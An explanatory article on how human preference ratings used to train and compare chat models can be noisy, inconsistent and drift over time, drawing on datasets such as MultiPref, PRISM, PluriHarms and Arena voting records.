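# Evaluation drift in human preference ratings: how judgements without a ground truth shift over time and affect model training

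## What would it mean for a preference rating to be right or wrong?

Developers of AI chat models pay people to judge the models' answers, and use these preference ratings to train new models and compare finished ones. Some judgements have a ground truth, an answer fixed independently of the rating, so someone can mark the rating right or wrong, but many do not. For example, one pair of answers in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, responds to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer is a 356-word numbered list of factors to consider, starting with style. The other is 53 words long and leaves the choice to personal preference. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this pair to illustrate how raters split over length.

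Suppose a rater votes for the long answer. That vote could be called a mistake for several reasons. The long answer might contain a false statement about silver that the rater missed. The rater might have skimmed and clicked on the answer that looked more thorough, but would pick the short one on a second reading. Or the developer might have asked raters to mark down padding, and this rater forgot. Each complaint assumes a different standard that the vote was meant to match, and if nobody has chosen a standard, it isn't clear that the vote can be a mistake at all. The training procedure uses the vote in the same way whichever complaint applies.

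### From votes to an updated model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes it in three stages. First, developers take a language model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on answers that people wrote. Second, raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to those comparisons. The reward model is often a language model with its output layer replaced so that it gives a single score to a prompt and answer. Third, developers update the first model so that its answers get high scores. RLHF is appealing partly because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

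When several people rate the same pair, developers usually keep only the majority's choice. Training then treats a three-to-one split over the necklace answers the same as a unanimous vote.

The third stage has a brake built into it. If $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $r(x,y)$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the model under training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model it started from, developers look for the $\pi$ that maximises

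$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \tau \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, grows as the model's probabilities over answers move away from their starting values, and $\tau$ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. When $\tau$ is low, optimisation strength is high, meaning that training pushes the model hard towards high-scoring answers. Developers want some penalty because the score is only an estimate. The reward model learned from answers that raters saw, and a model that moves far from those can produce answers that score highly but that no rater would like.

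Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, and in that solution the score of an answer can be written as

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ depends on the prompt alone. When two answers to the same prompt are compared, $c(x)$ cancels. Developers can therefore put the log-ratios where the scores would have gone and fit the language model to the votes directly. This saves a stage of work. It does nothing about the question of what the votes mean, since DPO rests on the same assumption that a single score per answer lies behind them.

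### Where human ratings still enter in 2026

Much training no longer uses human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program computes the reward, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution or by running tests on code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training (the training that follows the initial text prediction), recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a program returns the same score every time and costs almost nothing to run, but it says open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way. For the necklace question, for example, a program could count the words, but someone would first have to decide how many are too many.

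NVIDIA's published recipes illustrate how developers combine verifiable rewards with human preferences. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) places an RLHF stage between two rounds of verifiable-reward training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) also includes an RLHF stage. Its data come partly from HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences that NVIDIA released, and partly from a public collection of preferences from Arena, a website where visitors vote on the answers of anonymous models. Its reward model is a large language model that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers before scoring each one and ranking them. Not every current model needs a preference stage of its own. The smaller of the two models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) is trained only by fine-tuning on examples and with verifiable rewards.

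Anthropic still pays workers to do this job. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 lists preference selection among their tasks, along with safety evaluation and adversarial testing, and its *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes preference data from reinforcement learning. But Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

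AI judges have taken over some of the rating. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubric-based rewards, in which a language model checks an answer against a list of explicit criteria and the results are combined into one reward. Somebody still has to choose the criteria, and Liu and colleagues point out that many systems that rely on AI feedback keep some human supervision as an anchor. They regard verifiable rewards as a complement to human ratings, since a correctness check covers little of what people mean by helpfulness or tone. In *Position*, a paper on whether ratings reflect real preferences at all, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that preference data remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation, even if their share of training elsewhere shrinks.

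### Scores without a zero

To get from votes to scores, developers need a rule that connects them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

If the two scores are equal, raters are expected to prefer each answer 50% of the time. If A is the short necklace answer and 70% of raters prefer it, the gap between the scores is $r_A - r_B = \ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. A gap of 2 would mean that about 88% prefer A.

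The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 0.85 and 0 fit the votes as well as 100.85 and 100, or −4 and −4.85, and more comparisons would not favour one set over the others. Because raters compare answers to the same prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change the fit either. A reward model fitted only to comparisons therefore contains no information about whether either necklace answer is any good. Lambert makes the related point that the chosen answer is often not correct in any global sense, since the rater only preferred it to the alternative shown and both may have been wrong.

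The 70% could come from a hundred people of whom seventy firmly prefer short answers and thirty firmly prefer long ones, or from a hundred people who are all a little unsure and would each pick the short answer seven times in ten. The gap between the scores is 0.85 in both cases. The standard form of the model assumes that all raters share one set of underlying scores, which fits the second group but not the first.

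A vote for one answer over another is a relative verdict. An absolute verdict judges an answer, or a pair of answers, against a standard the rater holds in mind, as with a score out of five or a thumbs-down. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studies Arena, a site that collects both kinds of verdict. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and presses one of four buttons: the left answer is better, the right one is better, it's a tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names after the vote.

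In their model of a vote, the visitor perceives some quality in each answer, $q_a$ and $q_b$, and has a threshold $t$ below which an answer isn't acceptable. If both answers fall below the threshold, so that $\max(q_a, q_b) < t$, the visitor votes "both are bad". Otherwise the visitor picks the answer with the higher quality. If the long necklace answer has a quality of 5 and the short one has a quality of 6, a visitor with a threshold of 5.5 votes for the short answer and a visitor with a threshold of 6.5 rejects both, although they perceive the same qualities. The threshold is the kind of fixed point that the Bradley-Terry scale lacks, and it exists only in the visitor's mind.

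Subtracting one absolute score from another gives a relative verdict. In HelpSteer2, another NVIDIA dataset, raters scored each answer separately for helpfulness from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues treated a difference of one point as a slight preference and a difference of two or more as a significant one. If a rater becomes stricter and gives 3 and 2 where they once gave 4 and 3, both absolute verdicts change but the preference stays the same. At the bottom of the scale, greater strictness can change the preference too. A rater who once gave 2 and 1 can lower only the 2, which turns the slight preference into a tie.

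### What the vote was supposed to match

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely make clear what role their raters play. He distinguishes raters who extend the developer's own judgement, raters who supply evidence, and raters who have some authority to decide. These categories describe the raters' role, but ratings can also be classified by what each one might be about: a fact, the rater's own settled preference, or a standard that a developer or a population sets.

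A rating is easiest to call right or wrong when it concerns facts. If the long necklace answer included the claim that silver never tarnishes, a rater who judged it accurate would be wrong, however sincere. Because knowledge matters here, one jeweller's judgement might reasonably outweigh that of several laypeople. But a preference vote is seldom about facts alone. A rater could spot the error, consider it minor, and still find the long answer more useful.

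If a rating is meant to report the rater's own preference, nobody else's opinion can show it to be mistaken. It can still be wrong if the rater misclicks, misreads an answer, or has no preference and presses a button because the task requires it. Ghafouri and colleagues write that a genuine preference tends to stay the same over time, survive a rewording of the question, predict what the person actually chooses, and fit with the person's related attitudes. People often form a preference on the spot from whatever is salient. It would be odd to call a vote based on such a preference an error, because there is less of a settled preference for it to match.

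A developer's standard can make a sincere vote wrong. Under the rater guidelines in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), unnecessary verbosity "should be penalized", so a rater who votes for the 356 words out of a love of detail may have failed at the task. But the rater still has to decide which words were unnecessary, and the same guidelines allow the verdict "slightly better" for differences of personal preference. Coyne's clearest case of this role is OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they counted it against applicants for the rating job if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. When developers use raters this way, each vote is a prediction of the developers' own vote, so they can overrule any they dislike.

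A population's standard is harder to pin down because it depends on the question. If a rater is asked whether most people would prefer the short answer, the reply is a prediction that a survey could refute. If raters are polled on which answer they prefer themselves, no single reply can be an error about the population, but the poll as a whole can be wrong if the rater pool (the people whose ratings are collected in a given period) doesn't resemble the population. If the developer has given a representative group the right to decide, the group's votes set the standard. Someone could object to how the group was chosen or how its votes were combined, but could hardly object that a vote missed some further truth.

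Real instructions often leave this open. The InstructGPT raters were also told to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne observes that a rater could take this as a question about company policy, community standards or their own sense of the words. In the same year, Anthropic researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Two careful people working from such instructions may be answering different questions, which is one of several possible sources of disagreement. A dataset collected this way has a separate error rate for each target, because the same vote can be an error under one and good data under another.

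### Noise, bias and drift

Once the target is settled, the usual measurement terms apply. The construct is the quality that a rating is meant to measure, such as helpfulness. Suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 5, the long necklace answer deserves a 3 by the developer's standard. Raters' scores have a standard deviation of 1 and are on average 0.4 too high because the answer looks thorough. The random scatter around the average is rating noise, and the consistent error of 0.4 is rating bias. Averaging more independent ratings reduces the noise in the average but not the bias. The standard error of the average is 0.1 with a hundred raters and 0.01 with ten thousand, but in both cases the average will be near 3.4.

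However, the bias is only a bias relative to what the developer is trying to measure. If the developer had wanted to know what these raters like, their preference for thorough-looking answers would be part of the finding, and subtracting the 0.4 would introduce an error.

Evaluation drift is a change over time in the ratings that unchanged outputs receive. If the same long answer averages 3.4 in January and 2.9 in December, the ratings have drifted. This definition doesn't specify a cause. In the threshold model of Chen and colleagues, the share of "both are bad" votes on two unchanged models can rise because visitors judge differently, either by raising their thresholds or by reading more closely and noticing more flaws. It can also rise without any change in how visitors judge, if they bring harder prompts or if the interface or the way the models are served changes.

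Drift isn't necessarily a fault. Suppose the average rating for the same responses falls between January and December because people have come to expect more. Both averages can be accurate if the rating measures what people currently find acceptable, but not if it measures a fact that hasn't changed. Pooling the two months into one training set creates a problem, because a 3 from January and a 3 from December look identical but reflect different standards.

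Reliability is how consistently repeated measurement gives the same result, and validity is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to. A measurement can have high reliability but poor validity. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of a rater who reads "helpful" as "informative". This rater may give the same ratings month after month, and those ratings may express a real preference, but a developer who meant emotional support or practical use by "helpful" has measured something else. Interviews about how raters understand the criterion might reveal the mismatch, but repeating the questions wouldn't.

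Developers often check their data by measuring how much raters agree, commonly with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Using a version that gives extra weight to large disagreements, Zhang and colleagues report 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which are both low. If raters are judging facts or applying a developer's standard, low agreement means that many votes must be wrong. In a poll of people's tastes, it may simply reflect real differences, and Coyne advises against using agreement as a test of quality there.

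High agreement between raters is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, even when there is a correct answer. Suppose two raters independently judge pairs in which exactly one answer is correct, and each rater is right 90% of the time. They will agree on 82% of pairs, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. Two independent raters who are each wrong 90% of the time, perhaps because the wrong answers match a common misconception, will also agree on 82%. Adding many more such raters and taking a majority vote would make the first group's verdicts almost always right and the second's almost always wrong. A developer can tell the two groups apart only by checking some pairs against the facts.

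Removing samples on which raters disagree can also raise agreement in the remaining data, without making any single rating more accurate. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out samples with strong disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to restore those samples to study them.

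## Does the same person give the same rating twice?

If 70% of votes go to the short necklace answer, people may have firm but differing tastes, or they may all be unsure and each pick the short answer seven times in ten. The Bradley-Terry model can't distinguish these cases, but asking everyone to vote again would. People with firm tastes would always repeat their votes, while unsure people would repeat theirs only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 for picking the short answer twice, plus 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for picking the long one twice).

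Researchers rarely ask people to rate the same item twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported how often raters agreed with their own earlier labels. The measure is irrelevant to many of the other papers, but it matters for preference data. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the same person seldom rates the same answer again in the most widely used preference datasets, so they looked for repeats and near-repeats in two datasets that do contain them.

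### Contradictory scores in two datasets

In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people scored the harmfulness of requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to measure the similarity between prompts, where 1 means identical. They then paired ratings by the same person for prompts with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of such differences. By this rule, 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

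Many of the pairs behind both percentages weren't true repeats, so neither percentage measures how often people contradict themselves. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers, and people can reasonably give different answers different scores. The PluriHarms figure is based on seven pairs of requests. In four of them, the researchers considered one request worse, for example because it asked for a more graphic story about children hurting a cat. Raters gave the worse request a clearly higher score about 106 times. Those cases appear to count towards the 240, although a closer analysis in the same paper treats them as correct. That analysis leaves 78 of the 673 pairs of scores (11.6%) as strongly inconsistent. In 47 of these, a rater's scores for two requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. In the other 31, the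 rater scored the milder request as worse by more than 15 points.

The cleanest evidence is a set of 44 PRISM pairs in which the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Another gave 89 and then 15 to an accurate explanation of whether you can bury a geocache.

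The rater may have been unsure about the scale rather than the greeting, since it is hard to imagine a view about greetings that would produce 10, 50 and 100. A faultless reply could deserve 100 because nothing is wrong with it, or 50 because there is little to judge. A person whose absolute scores vary this way might still reliably prefer the friendly greeting to a rude one when comparing the two.

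### Four explanations for a changed score

Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four categories borrowed from survey research and psychology. The idea of a non-attitude goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same questions at different times were only weakly correlated. Many seemed to have no opinion to report. Survey researchers have since argued that such people answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and have found that the distribution of answers shifts a lot when "I don't know" is an option.

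Constructed preferences are preferences that people form on the spot. The psychologist Paul Slovic described them in 1995, drawing on decades of experiments. In one well-known result, people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate, although the two are the same. A constructed preference carries some information because it reflects something the person cares about, but the person may think of a different consideration on another occasion.

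The concept of measurement artefacts comes from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement. These artefacts arise from the task or from how the rater carried it out, as when people misunderstand the question or interpret a criterion such as "helpful" in different ways. The last category is genuine preference, which may still not be fully settled.

| Category | What lies behind the rating | Check proposed by Ghafouri and colleagues | Suggested handling |
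|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Ask for the same rating again later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A preference formed on the spot | Reword the item without changing its meaning | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion, low effort or an unclear question | Swap the order of the answers; interview raters about the criterion | Fix the question or screen raters |
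| Genuine preference | A real attitude | Rating should hold up under all of these | Use it for training |

They also suggest comparing a person's ratings of different items that involve the same value. Incoherent ratings could mean either that the person has no attitude or that they have a real one that hasn't settled.

They classified 25 of the 44 contradictory PRISM pairs (57%) as non-attitudes, including the greeting, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, 4 (9%) as artefacts and 1 (2%) as a genuine but unsettled preference. In a typical constructed preference, a rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye is a good role model, which the rater could see as balanced at one moment and evasive at another. The artefacts included scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that repeated the user's message. The genuine preference was scored 63 and 85, for a chatbot's agreement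 with a statement about people who lead insurrections.

These shares describe only contradictory ratings, since Ghafouri and colleagues chose the 44 pairs because they differed by at least 15 points. The 25 non-attitudes would be 12.5% of 200 repeated ratings but 2.5% of 1,000, so the 57% is a poor estimate of how common non-attitudes are in general.

The labels are also open to doubt. All 44 pairs failed the same check, a repeat of the same item, so the check couldn't sort them into four groups. The researchers sorted them by reading the content and asking, among other things, whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it. They decided that nobody could hold one about greetings and thanks, so they labelled all 18 contradictions on such content as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

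In a similar attempt by Abercrombie and colleagues, two experts read items on which raters had disagreed with each other or with themselves, and labelled each one as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The experts often disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task, and their final labels didn't explain how consistent the raters had been. Reading an item may therefore be a poor way to find out why someone changed their mind about it.

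### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. If inconsistency were only rating noise, the two halves should have had the same average. To test how this affects small rating projects, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took a majority verdict on whether it was harmful, meaning a score above 50. They report that leaving out the less consistent raters flipped the verdict for 18.6% of requests.

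The measure of inconsistency in this result doesn't involve repeated ratings, however. The researchers grouped different requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{expected variance of as many of the rater's scores drawn at random}}.$$

A ratio near 1 means that knowing a request's theme doesn't help predict how the person will score it. But a rater can have a high ratio without contradicting themselves. For example, one rater might score five requests about violence, ranging from mild to extreme, at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, which have a variance of 800. Another, who thinks that violence is always serious, might score them at 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, which have a variance of 50. If each rater's randomly drawn scores have a variance of 1,000, the first has a ratio of 0.8 and the second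 has a ratio of 0.05. The first rater counts as far less consistent, although both put the requests in the same order. The first rater is also more lenient, with an average score of 60 compared with 90.

Something like this could account for part of the correlation. Strict raters' scores bunch together near the top of the scale, which lowers their variance on harmful themes. The result therefore shows that two groups of people differ, and showing that either group is wrong would require some further standard. The flipped verdicts support this reading. Seventeen verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted, but 11 also changed when only the less consistent half did. The full pool's verdict looks like a compromise between the two groups, so removing either one can change it.

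A developer with a written definition of harm could check which group follows it better. Without one, a developer who drops the "inconsistent" raters effectively adopts a stricter policy on harm, and might believe they have only cleaned the data. Screening raters by background wouldn't avoid the problem, because demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would improve a reward model.

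### Repeated choices between the same two options

Preference training mostly uses comparisons between answers, so retests of choices are more directly relevant than retests of scores. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest of choices. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, where one answer drew on stored information about them. Ten participants came back three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% (34 of 46) when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% (17 of 29) when they had first called it "slightly better".

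Not all of the 24 changes were reversals, because participants could also say that the answers were about the same. People may waver more over close calls, which would explain the gap between strong and slight preferences, but with so few comparisons the gap could easily be chance. In response, the researchers trained and tested their reward model on only the 291 pairs with strong preferences. That probably makes the data more consistent, but it also discards the close calls, which may show how people make trade-offs.

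In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger retest, asking people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. They repeated six of the comparisons twice in every session. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions, held days apart. People departed from their own most common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so more when some differences between the patients favoured one and some favoured the other.

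That figure needs converting before it can be compared with the 68% above. A person who departs from their usual answer at random 20% of the time will give matching answers on two occasions 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so the hardest kidney choices were about as unstable as the choices between chatbot answers. The instability also made people harder to predict. When the researchers trained a separate preference model for each participant, the models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable.

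People don't necessarily answer more consistently when a question sounds more objective. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues had 16 people label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart, and their first and second labels matched 74.2% of the time. The rate was 74.4% for deciding whether a text was offensive and 72.6% for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which many researchers regard as a matter of fact. The texts were harder than usual, though, because the researchers chose ones that earlier raters had disagreed about.

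Ratings were much more consistent in some retests. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how alike two answers were on a five-point scale, and every repeated judgement was within one point of the original even though the answers appeared in reverse order. This test is lenient because one point is a quarter of the scale's range. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people who scored the sections of 50 research papers twice ranked them in much the same way both times. An AI model repeated its own scores even more closely, but the paper warns that a model can reproduce the same bias on every run. People may have been more consistent in these two studies because both tasks asked a narrower question than which answer they prefer.

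### Scores and choices can disagree

A rating can also change when the format of the question does. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected human scores from 1 to 7 for individual answers and, separately, human choices between pairs of the same answers. In 59% of 500 comparisons, people chose the lower-scoring answer, or only one method produced a tie. This is the best-known evidence, but it is now mainly of historical interest because the answers came from Alpaca-7B, a small early chat model.

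Most of the conflicts involved ties. In 14% of the comparisons, the scores favoured one answer and the choices favoured the other. That is about a third of the comparisons in which both methods produced a winner. In one example, raters who compared two answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, while raters who scored them separately marked the denser one down. But the scores and the choices came from different groups of 13 people, so some of the conflict must reflect disagreement between people. The study therefore can't show how often one person would contradict themselves.

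The format people used to judge answers affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on an AI model's scores and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the picked answers with those of a reference model, training on choices improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and training on scores improved it by 5.3. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were nearly equal, at 4.3 points for the model trained on choices and 5.0 for the one trained on scores.

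### Were the raters just careless?

People give different ratings even when they pass attention checks, which are items with an obvious answer that researchers often use to detect inattention. Keswani and colleagues still found instability after excluding everyone who failed a check. In *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) had people label possible hate speech twice, at least two weeks apart. The 22 people who passed every check repeated 74.5% of their labels, and including those who failed made little difference.

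But attention checks only catch people who miss something obvious. One of the 22 repeated only 20% of their labels, while choosing at random would have matched about half, so something had gone wrong that the checks didn't detect. Among the PRISM contradictions, the score of 47 for a reply that only echoed the user also looks like a result of skimming.

The pattern of changes is better evidence that carelessness isn't the whole explanation. In the kidney study, people changed their answers more often on comparisons that were hard for them, given the weight they placed on each factor, and somewhat more often when they took longer to decide. People who click without reading would tend to answer quickly, and would change their answers on easy comparisons too. Carelessness may still explain some of the changes, because the participants who were least stable overall answered faster than another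 unstable group whose general approach had stayed the same.

### Is a wavering preference still a preference?

Statisticians might reply that none of this requires new categories, because a richer noise model can handle unsteady raters. For example, the Bradley-Terry model can include a steadiness $k_i$ for each rater $i$:

$$P(\text{rater } i \text{ prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k_i(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

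With a score gap of 0.85, a rater with $k_i = 1$ picks the better answer 70% of the time, one with $k_i = 0.5$ picks it 60% of the time, and one with $k_i = 0$ chooses at random. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge such extensions but object that they blur the difference between a rating that contains no information and one that depends on the wording.

The formula can represent a coin-tosser, and someone could add a term for wording, but these terms are hard to estimate. If each item appears in only one wording, no model can estimate the effect of another wording. In PluriHarms, 22% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart to two versions of a question about finding weaknesses in an app, yet the average scores were almost the same, at 48 and 49, because the individual changes cancelled out, as rating noise does. For two versions of a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety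 systems, the averages were 80 and 65. If the two requests are equivalent, as one of the researchers judged, that gap is a rating bias, and adding more raters won't remove it.

A related objection is that someone who picks A over B 75% of the time does prefer A, if weakly. Ghafouri and colleagues agree, and they consider it defensible to train on such votes. But a retest may not show whether people have such weak preferences. If everyone has a 75% preference, two votes by the same person will match 62.5% of the time. The same is true if a quarter of people have firm preferences and the rest choose at random. In the first case every vote carries a little information, while in the second three quarters of the votes carry none. Ten votes per person would distinguish the cases, because about 6% of people would vote the same way every time in the first and 25% in the second. But few rating projects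 could afford that many votes, and people would start to remember their answers.

Some changes of mind may also be improvements. About half of the participants in the kidney study, 196 of 404, belonged to groups that tended to base their choices on fewer factors as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been getting tired, which would make their earlier choices the better guide to what they value, or that they may have been working out what mattered to them, which would favour the later ones. Both explanations can produce the same choices, so a developer would have to ask people for their reasons to tell them apart.

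## Do raters' standards change over time?

The kidney study compared choices that people made days apart. Over months, ratings can also drift in one direction. A fall in a chatbot's average score has several possible causes. The developer may have changed the model, users may have started asking harder questions, or the rating page may have a new layout. It's also possible that different people are doing the rating, or that the same people have become stricter.

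A company can change a model without changing its name. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, whose research Chen and colleagues cite, compared the March and June 2023 releases of ChatGPT's underlying model and found that they handled some tasks quite differently. Users who complained that ChatGPT was getting worse may therefore sometimes have been right. To find out whether raters' standards have changed, researchers need outputs, or at least models, that have stayed the same.

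### A different rater pool

Suppose 60% of raters prefer short answers, 40% prefer long ones, and everyone votes for the length they prefer. A long answer wins 40% of the votes. Next quarter the developer recruits raters from a different source, and the proportions are reversed. The same long answer now wins 60% of the votes, although no rater has changed their mind.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the long answer's score goes from 0.41 below the short one's to 0.41 above it. Reward models fitted separately to each quarter's votes would rank the two answers in opposite orders. If the developer pooled equal numbers of votes from both quarters, the two answers would get the same score. Relative verdicts do not protect against this kind of change. The developer could detect it by asking some of the first quarter's raters to vote again, because they would vote as they did before.

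Adding even one reviewer can distort a trend in ratings. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied Zara, an AI agent that conducts video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews on qualities such as coherence and response time. One reviewer scored recordings from every batch and worked alone until 21 May, when a stricter colleague joined and took about half of each later batch. In the batches they shared, their average scores differed by 0.79 standard deviations.

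Zhang and Esposito write the change in the average score between two batches as

$$\bar{y}_2 - \bar{y}_1 = (\theta_2 - \theta_1) + \sum_r (s_{r2} - s_{r1})\,\gamma_r + \text{noise}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the agent's actual reliability, $s_r$ is the share of recordings that reviewer $r$ scored, and $\gamma_r$ is how high or low that reviewer tends to score. If $\gamma$ is 0 for the original reviewer and −0.79 for the new, stricter one, giving the new reviewer half of the recordings lowers the average score by about 0.4 standard deviations. Zhang and Esposito estimate that the agent improved by 0.53 standard deviations over the period, so the change in reviewers hid most of the improvement.

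They could make this correction because the two reviewers' work overlapped. The correction also relies on each reviewer's strictness staying the same. Comparing reviewers can't reveal a change that they all share, so if both had become stricter by the same amount in the same month, the formula would have attributed the drop to the agent.

### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Arena's voting records come closer to the data needed to detect a change in raters' standards, because the site kept showing many older models alongside new ones. Visitors in 2023 and 2024 therefore judged some of the same models, without knowing which models they were judging.

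Chen and colleagues analysed votes cast between 1 May 2023 and 14 August 2024. They excluded model names that a company could redirect to a newer model. They kept the 1,260,967 votes in which both models had a fixed version, either a dated release such as gpt-4-0314 or a model with published weights such as llama-2-70b-chat. These votes cover 2,231 pairs of models.

They wanted to know whether visitors became more likely to press "both are bad", which in their model of a vote means that neither answer reached the visitor's threshold. The overall share of such votes wouldn't answer this, because it also depends on which models the site shows. If visitors reject a weak pair 30% of the time and a strong pair 10% of the time, showing the strong pair more often lowers the overall share without any change in the visitors. Chen and colleagues therefore fitted

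$$B_i = \alpha_p + \beta m_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $B_i$ is 1 if vote $i$ was "both are bad" and 0 otherwise, and $m_i$ is the number of months since May 2023. The term $\alpha_p$ gives each pair of models its own baseline, so $\beta$ reflects only changes in the verdicts on the same pair. The last term, $\varepsilon_i$, covers everything else that affects a single vote.

The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). In the 2024 votes alone, it rose by 1.91 points a month. For the same pair of models, the share was 17.8 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023.

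Across all votes on the site, however, the share of "both are bad" barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. Harsher judgements roughly offset a large improvement in the models over that period. A model drawn at random from the August 2024 votes would be expected to score about 78% against one drawn from the May 2023 votes.

Few pairs stayed on the site long enough to show the whole rise. Half of the votes came from pairs that visitors judged over about two months or less, so the long trend comes mostly from linking overlapping short periods. Only fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average. These pairs aren't independent, because some share models and visitors to the same site judged them all, but they show the direction of the change without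 a regression.

The speed of the rise is less certain. Pairs that visitors judged over at least six months show a rise of 1.10 points a month, and most of these pairs involved open models from 2023. A rise of 1.71 points a month couldn't last, because it would take the figure from 17% to 100% in about four years. The data end in August 2024, so they can't show whether the rise has slowed since.

### Did visitors still prefer the same models?

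A visitor who rejects both necklace answers may still like the short one better. Chen and colleagues therefore looked separately at votes that picked a winner. They used all the votes to determine which model in each pair was stronger overall, then tracked how often that model won. In 2024 the stronger model won about two thirds of the votes that picked a winner, with no trend over time. The 95% confidence interval for the total change over the 7.4 months ran from −1.9 to +1.9 points. "Both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points in the same months.

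The relative verdicts weren't stable throughout, though. In the early months the stronger model's share of wins fell by as much as 9.4 points from its May 2023 level. From December 2023 onwards it stayed between 4.1 and 6.0 points below that level. The straight-line trend for the whole period is +0.13 points a month, which hides the early fall because visitors cast 92% of their votes in 2024. The early votes were few and covered a small set of models, so the fall may be weak evidence about visitors in general. But a similar fall would occur if visitors became less attentive or less able to tell two models apart.

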